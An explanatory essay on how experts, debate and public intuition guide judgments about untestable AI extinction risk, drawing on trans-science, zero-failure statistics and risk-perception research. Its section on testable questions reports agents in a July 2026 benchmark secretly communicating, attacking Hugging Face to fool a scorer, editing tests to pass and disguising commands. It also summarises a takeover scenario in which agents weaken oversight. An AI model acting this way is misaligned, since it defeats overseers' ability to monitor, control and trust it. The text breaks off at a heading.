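# Expert authority, open debate and public intuition as guides to AI risks that cannot yet be tested

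## Why some technological risks cannot be tested in advance

A hard-to-test risk is a possible harm whose probability nobody can measure, by trial or from accident records, before someone has to decide what to do about it. The most disputed current example is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. Legislators, company boards and voters have to act before that probability is known, because developers keep building more capable systems. The eminent people they might turn to for help disagree widely about the risk.

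Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, as Fortune (2026) reported. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies the chips for training many of the most advanced AI systems. In September 2026 he called such predictions irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). A month later, Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) quoted him on Hinton's figure: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific."

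Hinton concedes much of this. In an interview that Fortune covered, he called his own number a "wild guess" and claimed only that the probability of an AI takeover is very likely above 1% and below 99%. He told the Guardian that he was trying to convey a serious danger rather than predict anything, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over (凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) gives a Chinese account of the interview). According to Geo News, he replied to Huang that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed.

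That reply applies to Huang too. He has said there is virtually no chance of extinction through AI by 2030, and he has no experiment behind that either. (The two men are also answering different questions. Someone could accept a near-zero chance by 2030 and a 10% chance by the 2050s without contradiction.)

### Three reasons the test is missing

Engineers usually learn how a machine fails by letting some machines fail, which works as long as people can still fix the design afterwards. They could not use the lessons of an irreversible disaster. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Hinton also distinguishes disasters people could recover from and those they could not. He said an AI "Chernobyl"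 could come this year or next, according to 444's Hungarian report *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). He meant a worldwide power cut, or a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week, and he expects that people would recover and pay attention. If AI took over, however, he said humans would get no second chance, according to 凤凰网.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both worried researchers and their critics use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" more or less interchangeably. They proposed keeping "existential risk" for the risk of extinction. Philosophers define existential catastrophe more broadly, as either human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, a definition that includes Christiano's worry.

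A risk can also be untestable because the technology does not exist yet. Nobody has built the superintelligence that people warn about, a system far more capable than people and able to take control from them. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out where the two opposed forecasts in its title agree. The *AI 2027* group expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, possibly as far as superintelligence. Until superintelligence exists, every experiment has to use a weaker system, and people disagree about whether weaker systems behave as a superintelligence would.

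Other dangers come from existing technology but occur too rarely to appear in any record. In the early 1970s, a catastrophic reactor accident was a danger of this kind. Reactors existed and a country could survive losing one, but they had not run for long enough to estimate the accident rate from experience. The AI that the warnings concern does not exist yet, and if the warnings are right, a catastrophe could not be undone. People disagree about whether such a catastrophe is also improbable.

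### Trans-science

In *Science and trans-science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) called problems of this kind trans-scientific, meaning that they are questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

Weinberg's example is the effect of low-dose radiation on mice. Regulators at the time accepted a yearly radiation dose to the public of roughly 150 millirem. A straight-line extrapolation from experiments at much higher doses implies that 150 millirem raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Weinberg wrote that checking this directly at the 95% confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. Even at 60% confidence it would take 195 million, so nobody will ever run the experiment, although the question is clear.

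Engineers had no record of reactor catastrophes from which to estimate the risk, so they drew up trees of component failures and combined the known failure rates of the parts. This gave an estimate of roughly one catastrophe per ten million reactor-years. Weinberg distrusted such figures, partly because they were too small to check and partly because nobody could prove that the trees included every way a reactor could fail. The difficulty of proving that every possible failure has been included also applies to the safety calculations physicists made for the first atomic bomb and for particle colliders.

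Weinberg used a reactor example to separate questions science can answer from those it cannot. If every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed at the moment the turbine tripped, all experts agreed that a catastrophe would follow unless engineers had added further protection, so science could answer that part. But equally qualified experts disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail at once. Some called the event incredible and others did not, and Weinberg thought they had no way to settle it. The AI dispute is even less settled, because people also disagree about what would happen if a superintelligent system existed, and some doubt that it would turn against human interests at all.

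A reply in *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. The objection is a good one, and AI risk does not fit neatly into either group. It seems to belong with the "not yet" questions, because somebody may one day build the system and see what happens. But if the pessimists are right, that experiment ends in catastrophe. If they are wrong, it produces a single good outcome, which proves much less than most people would guess.

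### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that something goes wrong with probability *p* at each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now look for the largest *p* that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so

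*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the "rule of three". After *n* trials and no failures, the data still allow, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, put the rule to their fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths at all; they gave it for more than 30 cases. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of 3%. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, uses proofreading: twenty pages without a typo still allow typos on 15% of pages, and two hundred clean pages bring the limit down to 1.5%. (The exact figure for twenty pages is 13.9%, so the shortcut holds up reasonably well even there.)

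The shortcut doesn't work for a single trial, but the equation does, and it gives *p* = 0.95. Good behavior from one superintelligent system would therefore be compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

At the other extreme, Weinberg imagined running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, or ten million reactor-years, to check the one-in-ten-million estimate. Even if the estimate were exactly right, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no accident, and an accident-free record would only rule out rates above three in ten million.

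Assuming independent trials with a constant *p* is also optimistic for AI. Each new model differs from the last and is usually more capable, so the good behavior of last year's models is not a sample of how next year's will behave. And the rule assumes that someone notices a failure when it happens.

Bayesian statistics, which combines data with a prior (a probability held before the data came in), does not get around the problem. One common "uninformative" prior turns *n* trials without a failure into an estimated failure probability of 1/(*n* + 2), and another gives 1/(2*n* + 2). For twenty trials the estimates are 4.5% and 2.4%, nearly a factor of two apart, although both priors are supposed to be neutral. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that people should put what they know into the prior and be "candid" rather than "conservative". For superintelligence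 *n* is zero, so both formulas give one half, which is only the starting assumption.

Much of the disagreement is about what to assume when there have been no trials, which the rule of three cannot settle. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad said that he does not think existential risk is very high, and that the more speculative claims about it lack the kind of evidence he admires in charitable work on global health. Hinton argues from the same lack of data that nobody can be confident of a figure below 1%.

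### What researchers can test in AI today

Researchers can answer many questions about present systems. In a capability evaluation, they give a model a set of tasks and count how many it completes. In one such set, ExploitGym, an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer by itself) receives software with a specified flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. The score shows whether a system can do a task. To learn what the system does without being asked, researchers have to observe it, in staged trials or, as in July 2026, by accident.

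That month the AI company OpenAI ran the ExploitGym benchmark on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators afterwards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Because of a fault in the benchmark, many had received a task they could not solve honestly. To METR, the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack fell outside their assigned tasks.

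Earlier cases were much smaller. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that six months earlier the typical incident was a single agent editing a test so that its work would pass, or opening an answer file it was not supposed to see.

The break-in is a partial test. It refutes the claim that such things never happen, which no clean record could prove. Hinton compared the summer's incidents to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, according to the news site 444. But nobody designed the episode to measure how often such incidents happen, and METR described several limits to the investigation. The team of three spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI set the period under study and could redact non-public information. There was so much material that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described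 as often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full inquiry into such an incident should establish. The items on that list that matter most for extrapolation are whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

Cotra does extrapolate, stressing that the opinion is hers alone. She writes that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the scenario she describes, agents set up a lasting covert operation inside an AI company, which she thinks they will probably be able to do within six months. They draw later and more capable models into it and weaken the systems meant to catch them. Meanwhile, the company hands over more and more of its work,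 until the agents in effect control the development of their successors. By then, governments and armies may depend on the AI systems too.

Researchers have observed agents coordinating against instructions but have not observed any of the later steps, so "50% of the way" cannot be measured against a known endpoint. One commenter on her essay listed possible mechanisms for a takeover and doubted that most would be available within six months. Another suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description for systems that were trying very hard to complete a task and found communication and concealment useful for it. On that reading, agents with a solvable task and a well-guarded scorer might have done neither, and the incident is weak evidence about long-term aims.

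Cotra argues against waiting for more data because the July agents were barely trying to hide from people, and later ones might. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had already disguised the command it was running. If agents get better at concealment, a year with no known incidents could mean either that they behaved or that nobody caught them.

### What people use in place of a test

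People still form beliefs about the untested steps, mainly in three ways. One is intuition, a person's own sense of how dangerous something is. Hinton's car example appeals to intuition, because the listener feels that 10% is too much without checking anything.

Expert authority is another guide to risks that cannot yet be tested. People defer to an expert when they adopt a belief because they judge that the expert knows better, without checking the reasons. They rely on testimony, the fact that the expert believes something, which is only as reliable as the expert's knowledge and honesty. Much of the exchange between Hinton and Huang is about whose testimony to trust. Huang denies that a scientist's number counts for more because a scientist said it, and Hinton points out that Nvidia profits from rapid AI development, but neither remark is about AI systems. Weinberg thought this attention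 to the speaker was proper in trans-science, where an expert's credibility matters at least as much as competence.

An object-level argument is about the risk itself and stays the same whoever makes it. The standard one, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, starts with the claim that it is difficult to specify exactly what people want from an AI system. It then holds that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Such a system might improve itself rapidly, would resist correction, and would eventually be too capable for people to stop. A reader can go through this argument and find the step that fails to convince them. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, rejects an early step because she does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Checking the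 argument this way does not test the risk, since every premise about the future system could be plausible and still wrong.

The third substitute is open debate, the public exchange of such arguments. Much of the debate about AI has taken place outside academic journals. Thorstad complained to Pierson and Gibert that early discussions on internet forums have "infiltrated" academic and public debate about AI ethics, while Swoboda and colleagues found that the sceptics, too, make their case mostly in the media and in blog posts. Weinberg favoured open debate on trans-scientific questions, and partly credited it for the heavier safety systems of American reactors at a time when Soviet engineers were still building pressurised water reactors without containment shells. He also noticed that once the public starts discussing an unlikely accident, it seems far more plausible than the engineers who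 first described it intended.

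## How people judge a danger they have never experienced

Nuclear power also drew psychologists to the subject. By the late 1970s many Americans feared reactors more than activities that killed far more people, and it was unclear whether they misjudged the number of deaths or meant something other than deaths by "risk". In 1978, to find out which, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on the same set of scales and looked for patterns in the ratings. Researchers now call this approach the psychometric paradigm.

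### Dread and the unknown

The 76 participants in the 1978 study were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. They kept the tasks and wording as close to the original as they could.

Participants in both studies judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Some judged the risk of dying from each one. They ranked the items, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky. The others scored benefits in the same way. Everyone then rated all 30 hazards from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics. They rated how voluntary the risk is, how soon it kills, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, and how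 far skill or care can avert it. They also rated how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction", and how likely death is if something goes wrong.

The nine ratings overlap considerably. For example, people tend to think they can control the hazards they choose for themselves. Fischhoff and his colleagues therefore ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces overlapping ratings to a smaller number of underlying factors, and found that two were enough. A hazard scores high on "dread" if it is catastrophic, usually fatal and frightening at gut level. In later studies, this factor also included lack of control and an unequal split of risks and benefits. A hazard scores high on "unknown" if it is new, if its harm is delayed, and if neither scientists nor the people exposed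 understand it well.

Nuclear power does badly on most of this. These are average ratings from Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants, with two more familiar hazards beside it:

| Characteristic (what a 7 means) | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taken on involuntarily | 5.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Unknown to the people exposed | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Avoidable by skill or care | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
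| Kills many people at once | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Dreaded | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Certain to be fatal if it goes wrong | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Overall perceived risk (least risky item = 10) | 64 | 50 | 20 |

X-rays expose people to radiation as well, but patients meet them one at a time in a hospital, and hardly anyone dreads them.

In *Rating the Risks*, the 1978 team compared three groups of laypeople with a small group of professional risk assessors. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of the 30 items. The third lay group, from a businesspeople's club, the Active Club, ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it 20th. The experts' scores followed the number of deaths per year so closely that the experts seem to have treated "risk" and "annual deaths" as the same thing. None of the nine characteristics predicted their scores.

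The laypeople's scores were only moderately related to annual deaths, partly because much of their ranking came from beliefs about a rare disaster. When the researchers asked how many people nuclear power would kill in a particularly disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. These beliefs were far more pessimistic than the official Reactor Safety Study, which had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths and the odds against it at two million to one in any year, assuming 100 reactors. But the official figures were themselves estimates of an accident that nobody had observed, the kind of figure Weinberg distrusted. The experts had good data on deaths that had already happened but much worse data on the accident people feared.

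Laypeople in 2013 ranked the risks of 30 items much as laypeople had in 1978. The two rankings correlate at 0.83, and in 2013 nuclear power came second only to handguns. But individuals agreed with each other less about risk, scoring 0.37 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), compared with 0.50 in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber point out that their sample was more diverse than the 1978 one, which came from a single civic organisation in Oregon, so the lower score need not mean that Americans now disagree more.

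### How much the two factors explain

Lennart Sjöberg of the Stockholm School of Economics is the most persistent critic of this research. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argues that replications prove little because nearly all of them use the same misleading method, averaging the ratings over all participants before analysing them. Dread and novelty seem to explain almost all the variance in the averaged ratings. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* calls this a "statistical illusion" and says they explain only about 20% of the variance in individual people's ratings. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* also gives 20%, and perhaps 15% for how much risk a person will tolerate.

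Simple arithmetic shows how averaging can do this. Suppose that dread accounts perfectly for the differences between hazards in the average rating, and that individuals scatter around those averages, independently of each other, with four times as much variance. For the mean of *N* people, the scatter shrinks by a factor of *N*, so the share of variance that dread explains is

1 / (1 + 4/*N*).

For one person this is 20%, and for the average of 75 people it is 95%. Both figures are correct and come from the same imaginary data. The 95% applies to why people in general fear reactors more than X-rays, while the 20% is closer to what we would want to know about one person's fear of reactors.

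Comparing the two figures is not quite fair. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, noticed that researchers who stopped averaging people's ratings had usually also switched from studying differences between hazards to studying differences between people. Using a survey in Santiago, Chile, they separated these changes and found that each lowered the explained variance by a similar amount. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reports that the classic factors explain individuals' judgments better than people had thought. Sjöberg's figure therefore seems to be a fair warning about individuals' judgments but to understate how well the factors explain the ranking of hazards.

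His complaint about the word "dread" is harder to answer. He thinks that researchers have not measured it properly, and the wording of the scale supports him, since it asks whether *people* have great dread of a hazard and not whether the respondent does. Saying that people dread something is also very close to saying that it is dangerous, so a strong correlation between the two answers isn't much of an explanation. (For nuclear waste sites, according to Times Higher Education, the belief that the hazard is "unnatural" accounts for most of the opposition, and neither novelty nor dread matters as much.)

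### Feelings and remembered examples

Rating scales record people's judgments but don't show how they reached them. One proposed mechanism is the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing by whether they feel good or bad about it. Someone who likes nuclear power would then call it useful and safe, and someone who dislikes it would say the opposite. In reality, high benefit need not mean low risk, and dangerous technologies often stay in use because they are useful.

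In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues tested whether people judge risks and benefits separately. They asked students to rate both for a range of hazards, and made some of them answer under time pressure. Time pressure strengthened the link between high benefit and low risk in their ratings. If the students had worked out the two ratings separately, hurrying should have made their answers noisier and weakened any link. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about only one side, for instance that nuclear power has large benefits. Many then changed their view of the other side too, although they had learned nothing about it.

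The second experiment matters because students under time pressure may simply mark two neighbouring scales consistently to finish quickly. That would not explain why information about benefits lowers the perceived risk.

Fox-Glassman and Weber found that average perceived risk and average perceived benefit were unrelated across 30 hazards. Their design could not have detected the affect heuristic, which concerns how one person judges both risk and benefit, because some people rated the risks and others rated the benefits.

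People also judge how often something happens by how easily they can think of examples, a method Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973 as availability. It works well enough for things people encounter at random, but badly when the examples come from newspapers, which report murders and leave out most deaths from diabetes.

Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that availability shaped some of their results. Between 1978 and 2013, small private aircraft and handguns moved about two points on the seven-point scale towards "kills many people at once". The researchers ran the survey in August 2013, weeks after an airliner had crashed at San Francisco and a gunman in Florida had left seven people dead. Skiing and mountain climbing moved the same way, and the press had covered two deadly avalanches. This is plausible but it is a guess after the fact, because nobody asked the participants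 what they had been thinking of. (The airliner was not a small private aircraft, either.)

People have no examples of human extinction to remember, so they have to use substitutes, such as films, smaller incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face, or other people's comparisons, like Hinton's car that might roll over. But how easily someone can picture a car crash is not evidence about superintelligent systems. Being unable to picture human extinction is also not evidence that it will not happen.

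### Balanced information about nanotechnology

Perhaps people form rough impressions only because they know so little, and would agree more if they were given the facts. Nanotechnology, engineering with structures a few billionths of a metre across, was a good way to test this in the 2000s because hardly anyone had heard of it.

In an experiment published as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), Dan Kahan and colleagues asked 1,862 American adults whether the benefits of nanotechnology outweighed its risks. Some had first read balanced information about possible risks and benefits, while others had received no information. About 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology before the study, according to a research brief from the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), yet 90% had an opinion straight away. People's emotional reactions to nanotechnology explained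 more of the variation in these opinions than anything else the researchers measured.

Polls had shown that the few people who knew about nanotechnology mostly liked it. Many observers inferred that the rest of the public would like it too as they learned about it, which they called the familiarity hypothesis. The experiment did not support this. People who read the balanced information were more divided than those who had read nothing. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), readers with pro-commerce values tended to conclude that the benefits were larger, while readers with egalitarian values tended to conclude the opposite. Kahan and his colleagues call this cultural cognition, meaning that people interpret evidence about a risk in ways that fit their values. Cultural cognition also offers another explanation of the polls. People who like technology in general probably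 both read about nanotechnology and approve of it, without the reading causing the approval.

How worrying this is depends on what the question measured. Whether benefits "outweigh" risks is partly a value judgment, so two readers could agree on every fact in the text and still reasonably move in opposite directions because they weigh jobs and profits against pollution differently. But if they came away with different beliefs about how likely the harms were, something has gone wrong. A single question about the balance of risks and benefits cannot distinguish these cases, and many polls on AI use a similar question.

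The experiment was also short. Participants read one text and couldn't ask questions, so it doesn't show that people stay divided after months of argument. But it does make a plan to settle the AI dispute by handing out a balanced leaflet hard to defend.

### Percentages and odds

When people have only a vague sense of a danger, the number they give a pollster depends heavily on the form in which they are asked to give it. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists selected for accuracy in earlier tournaments) argued about threats to humanity. They also surveyed members of the public. When they asked for odds, in the form "1 in so many", instead of percentages, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower.

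The percentage version included a sample of 912 college graduates. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) reports that they put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. A chance a million times smaller would be 1 in 50 million. With a world population of 8 billion, 2% means 160 million expected deaths, and 1 in 50 million means 160. A government that took the 2% literally would treat AI as its most urgent problem, but at 1 in 50 million it could justify very little work on the risk.

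This is a framing effect, in which the wording or response format changes people's answers without giving them new information. A likely cause is that most people never use percentages below 1. They know percentages from elections and weather forecasts, where the interesting values lie between 5 and 95, so someone who means "possible, but I really doubt it" writes 1% or 2%. Odds remind people of lotteries, so they express the same doubt as one in a million or one in a hundred million. The examples of rare events shown with the odds question may also have lowered the answers, in which case the format explains only part of the difference.

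Neither number is the public's real estimate. Most respondents probably had no estimate until someone asked for one, and what they had was closer to "unlikely but worth mentioning". So a poll that reports a public extinction risk of 2%, 5% or 10% shows very little about how large people think the risk is. Comparisons are more reliable. If the same people answer in the same format about AI and asteroids, the order of their answers probably shows which risk they think is larger, and a change from one year to the next under identical wording probably shows a change in opinion.

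A smaller inconsistency in another survey shows the same weakness. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 American adults about the prospect of AI systems that can perceive and feel. Among those asked for the year by which such a system would be 90% likely, the median answer was 2075. Yet the median answer for the chance that it would never happen was 25%, which leaves at most a 75% chance by any date. The question about years had no option for "never", so doubters had to name a date.

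Specialists also answer in percentages. They are more used to probabilities, and many had already thought about the question, so the format should affect them less. But even a far weaker effect would matter. If asking for odds instead lowered a specialist's estimate of 3% by a factor of only a hundred, the estimate would be 0.03%.

### AI on the same scales

Extinction through AI is easy to place on most of the nine scales. It would kill everyone, so it is as catastrophic and as fatal as a hazard can be. The people exposed did not choose the risk and could not escape it through personal skill. The technology is new, and scientists disagree about what it will do. On these scales it looks worse than nuclear power, so going by the findings from the 1970s, laypeople should fear it far more than experts do.

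Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, compared the available figures in 2023 and found that college graduates and specialists gave similar estimates. The college graduates' figure was 2%, while the median was 3% among the AI specialists in the tournament and 2% among specialists in other dangers. He writes that the basis for this agreement "currently remains obscure".

Some of this similarity may come from the question format, since people often give small whole numbers such as 2% or 3% when asked for a percentage. The samples matter too, because college graduates don't represent the general public, and specialists who volunteer for a long tournament about human extinction aren't typical of their field. But the old gap between laypeople and experts also arose partly because the experts of the 1970s scored hazards by counting deaths. Extinction from AI has no annual death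 toll, so specialists have to use argument and judgment, which dread can also influence. Sjöberg holds that experts perceive risks much as the public does, except that they give drastically lower ratings to risks they are responsible for managing. That exception is a reason for caution when an AI company's staff vouch for their own product, though some of the loudest warnings have come from such staff.

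Mandel collected forecasts from Metaculus, a website where anyone can register predictions, of when an AI catastrophe would come if one comes this century. Between the start of November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and July 2023, the forecasters' combined estimate moved from July 2050 to August 2038. Mandel thinks the new chatbots made the danger more salient, which is an example of the availability heuristic. But ChatGPT was also real evidence that AI was advancing quickly, so even a calm forecaster would have moved the date somewhat closer. The war in Ukraine put nuclear weapons in the news over the same period, yet the forecasters' view of nuclear war as a cause of catastrophe changed much less, which suggests that vividness alone does not explain the change in the AI forecast.

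Even practised forecasters have trouble keeping such numbers consistent. In July 2023, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that a global catastrophe, if one happened, would be caused by AI at 41%, nuclear war at 33%, biotechnology at 27%, climate change or geoengineering at 5% and nanotechnology at 3%. These estimates add up to 109%, which is impossible if each catastrophe has one cause. Different groups of people answered each question, and each group apparently slightly overestimated the danger it was judging.

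### What laypeople may be counting

Fischhoff has long resisted the conclusion that the League members of 1978 were wrong about nuclear power, though they were if "risk" means annual deaths. In his guide to risk controversies for the National Academies, he argued that the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risk is misconceived, and that laypeople and experts are often solving different problems.

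Suppose mountaineering and a chemical plant each kill 100 people a year, but the plant's victims live nearby, never agreed to the risk and receive none of the profit. An expert who counts deaths will score the two equally. Someone who finds the plant worse has made no factual mistake, because they are also counting consent and fairness. Several of the psychometric scales reflect considerations like these. Fox-Glassman and Weber report that whether people chose a risk, and whether they can control it, now weigh more heavily in the dread factor than they did in 1978.

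A few companies decide how fast to build AI systems that critics say endanger everyone, and the profits go mainly to those companies and their investors. Someone could accept the lowest probability of extinction any expert has offered and still object that nobody asked for their consent. They may also be considering the irreversible loss of control that Christiano warned of, which an estimate of extinction risk leaves out.

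The survey by Dreksler and colleagues gives this some support, though it concerns AI with feelings rather than catastrophe. They put the same questions to the public and to 582 AI researchers, and the two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly, but their policy answers did. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17% of the researchers, and 66% wanted regulation immediately, compared with 41%. So people who expect roughly the same future can disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to bring it about. The survey doesn't show why. The public may care more about consent, or the researchers may dislike restrictions on their own work. Part of the gap may also arise because more of the public thought such systems more dangerous than other AI (59%, compared with 46% of the researchers).

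The same intuitions become a problem when they influence answers about probability. Someone angry at being put at risk may tell a pollster "20%" to mean "this is outrageous", and the poll will record it as a belief about the likelihood of extinction. The affect heuristic suggests that people do this often and without noticing. A survey can ask separately how likely the harm is and whether the risk is acceptable, as the 1978 study did, but people find the second question hard. Fox-Glassman and Weber saw in their pilot that it wore participants out, and some of the final answers are peculiar. On average, people thought the present risk from handguns was about right but wanted skiing to be several times safer. The question must be harder still for a technology that does not exist yet, because there is no present level of risk to judge.

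## How warnings and incidents change public opinion

Hardly anyone who answers a poll about AI has seen a system do something dangerous. People read about the July break-in at Hugging Face, or heard about it from a friend, after reporters, company spokespeople and politicians had chosen which parts to pass on. Two theories of how alarm spreads this way, social amplification and the availability cascade, predate the current dispute by decades.

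### Social amplification

Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework in 1988. They wanted to explain why some accidents that kill few people cause national controversies, while smoking and radon gas in homes, which kill many, cause much less alarm.

Their account starts with an accident, or just a report that one is possible. The news then passes through what they call amplification stations, such as scientists, journalists, officials, campaign groups and friends. Each station selects details and adds an interpretation. Alarm tends to grow when coverage is heavy, when experts contradict each other in public, when the story is dramatic, and when its words carry associations, as "rogue agents" does. In response, people stop buying a product, oppose a building project or write to their representatives. Journalists report the lost sales and new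 laws that result, and the process starts again. A station can also reduce alarm, for example by presenting a serious fault as routine.

The accident at Three Mile Island, to which Hinton compared this summer's AI incidents, killed nobody at the time. It still led to stricter rules and higher costs for reactors elsewhere, because many people took it as a sign that engineers understood the technology less well than they had claimed. Slovic calls this an accident's signal value. Reacting to it can be reasonable, because a small failure in an unfamiliar system may be the first evidence of a large flaw, whereas a train crash usually reveals little new about trains.

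Describing public concern as "amplified" suggests that someone knows how serious the risk is. For radon, researchers can compare the level of alarm with the number of deaths. They cannot do this for a risk that is hard to test, so they can use the theory of amplification to explain how concern about AI spreads, but not to judge whether that concern is excessive.

### Availability cascades

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more specific mechanism, the availability cascade. It begins when somebody says in public that a danger is serious. Listeners who know little about it treat the statement as information and repeat it. Repetition makes the danger easier to call to mind, so it seems more likely even to people who have learned nothing new. Once concern is widespread, people also start to protect their reputations. Doubters keep quiet to avoid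 looking callous or foolish, and politicians promise action. Newcomers then hear almost no dissent and take the silence for agreement. Kuran and Sunstein call people who start a cascade deliberately "availability entrepreneurs".

Part of this is an information cascade, in which people copy earlier opinions and set aside what they know themselves. Suppose that people speak in turn, and that each has a private impression of whether a technology is dangerous, which is right 60% of the time. If the first two speakers agree, the third should side with them even if her own impression differs, because it is two against one. Everyone after her is in the same position, since her answer told them nothing new. (If the first two disagree, they cancel out and the next two start afresh.) Two speakers are both right with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.4² = 0.16, so the chance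 that the crowd settles on the wrong answer is

0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) ≈ 31%.

One person alone would be wrong 40% of the time, and a nearly unanimous crowd of a thousand people who heard each other's views is only slightly more reliable. If the same thousand people had voted without hearing each other, the majority would almost certainly have been right. A poll taken afterwards would show a large majority in either case.

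People can copy reassurance in the same way, and ridicule can silence the worried as effectively as outrage silences the doubtful.

### A false alarm and a justified one

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his co-authors published a paper in *The Lancet* on twelve children that suggested a link between the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Newspapers ran the story for years, and reporters pressed the prime minister to say whether his baby had received the vaccine. In England, the share of two-year-olds who had been vaccinated fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. By then a Danish study of more than half a million children had found no more autism among those who had received the vaccine. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

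The ozone scare also began with one short paper, in which the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in 1974 that the gases in spray cans would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Nobody had measured any loss, and manufacturers disputed the theory. Americans still cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the United States banned the gases from most sprays. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole. Far more ozone had been lost than models had predicted, because they had left out reactions on ice clouds, so the people who gave up spray cans had, if anything, underestimated the danger.

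The two scares looked much the same at the time. In each, a scientist had a small amount of evidence, press coverage was heavy, and there was a household product to avoid. The level of public fear did not show which alarm was justified, and only later measurements settled the question.

### The United States in September 2026

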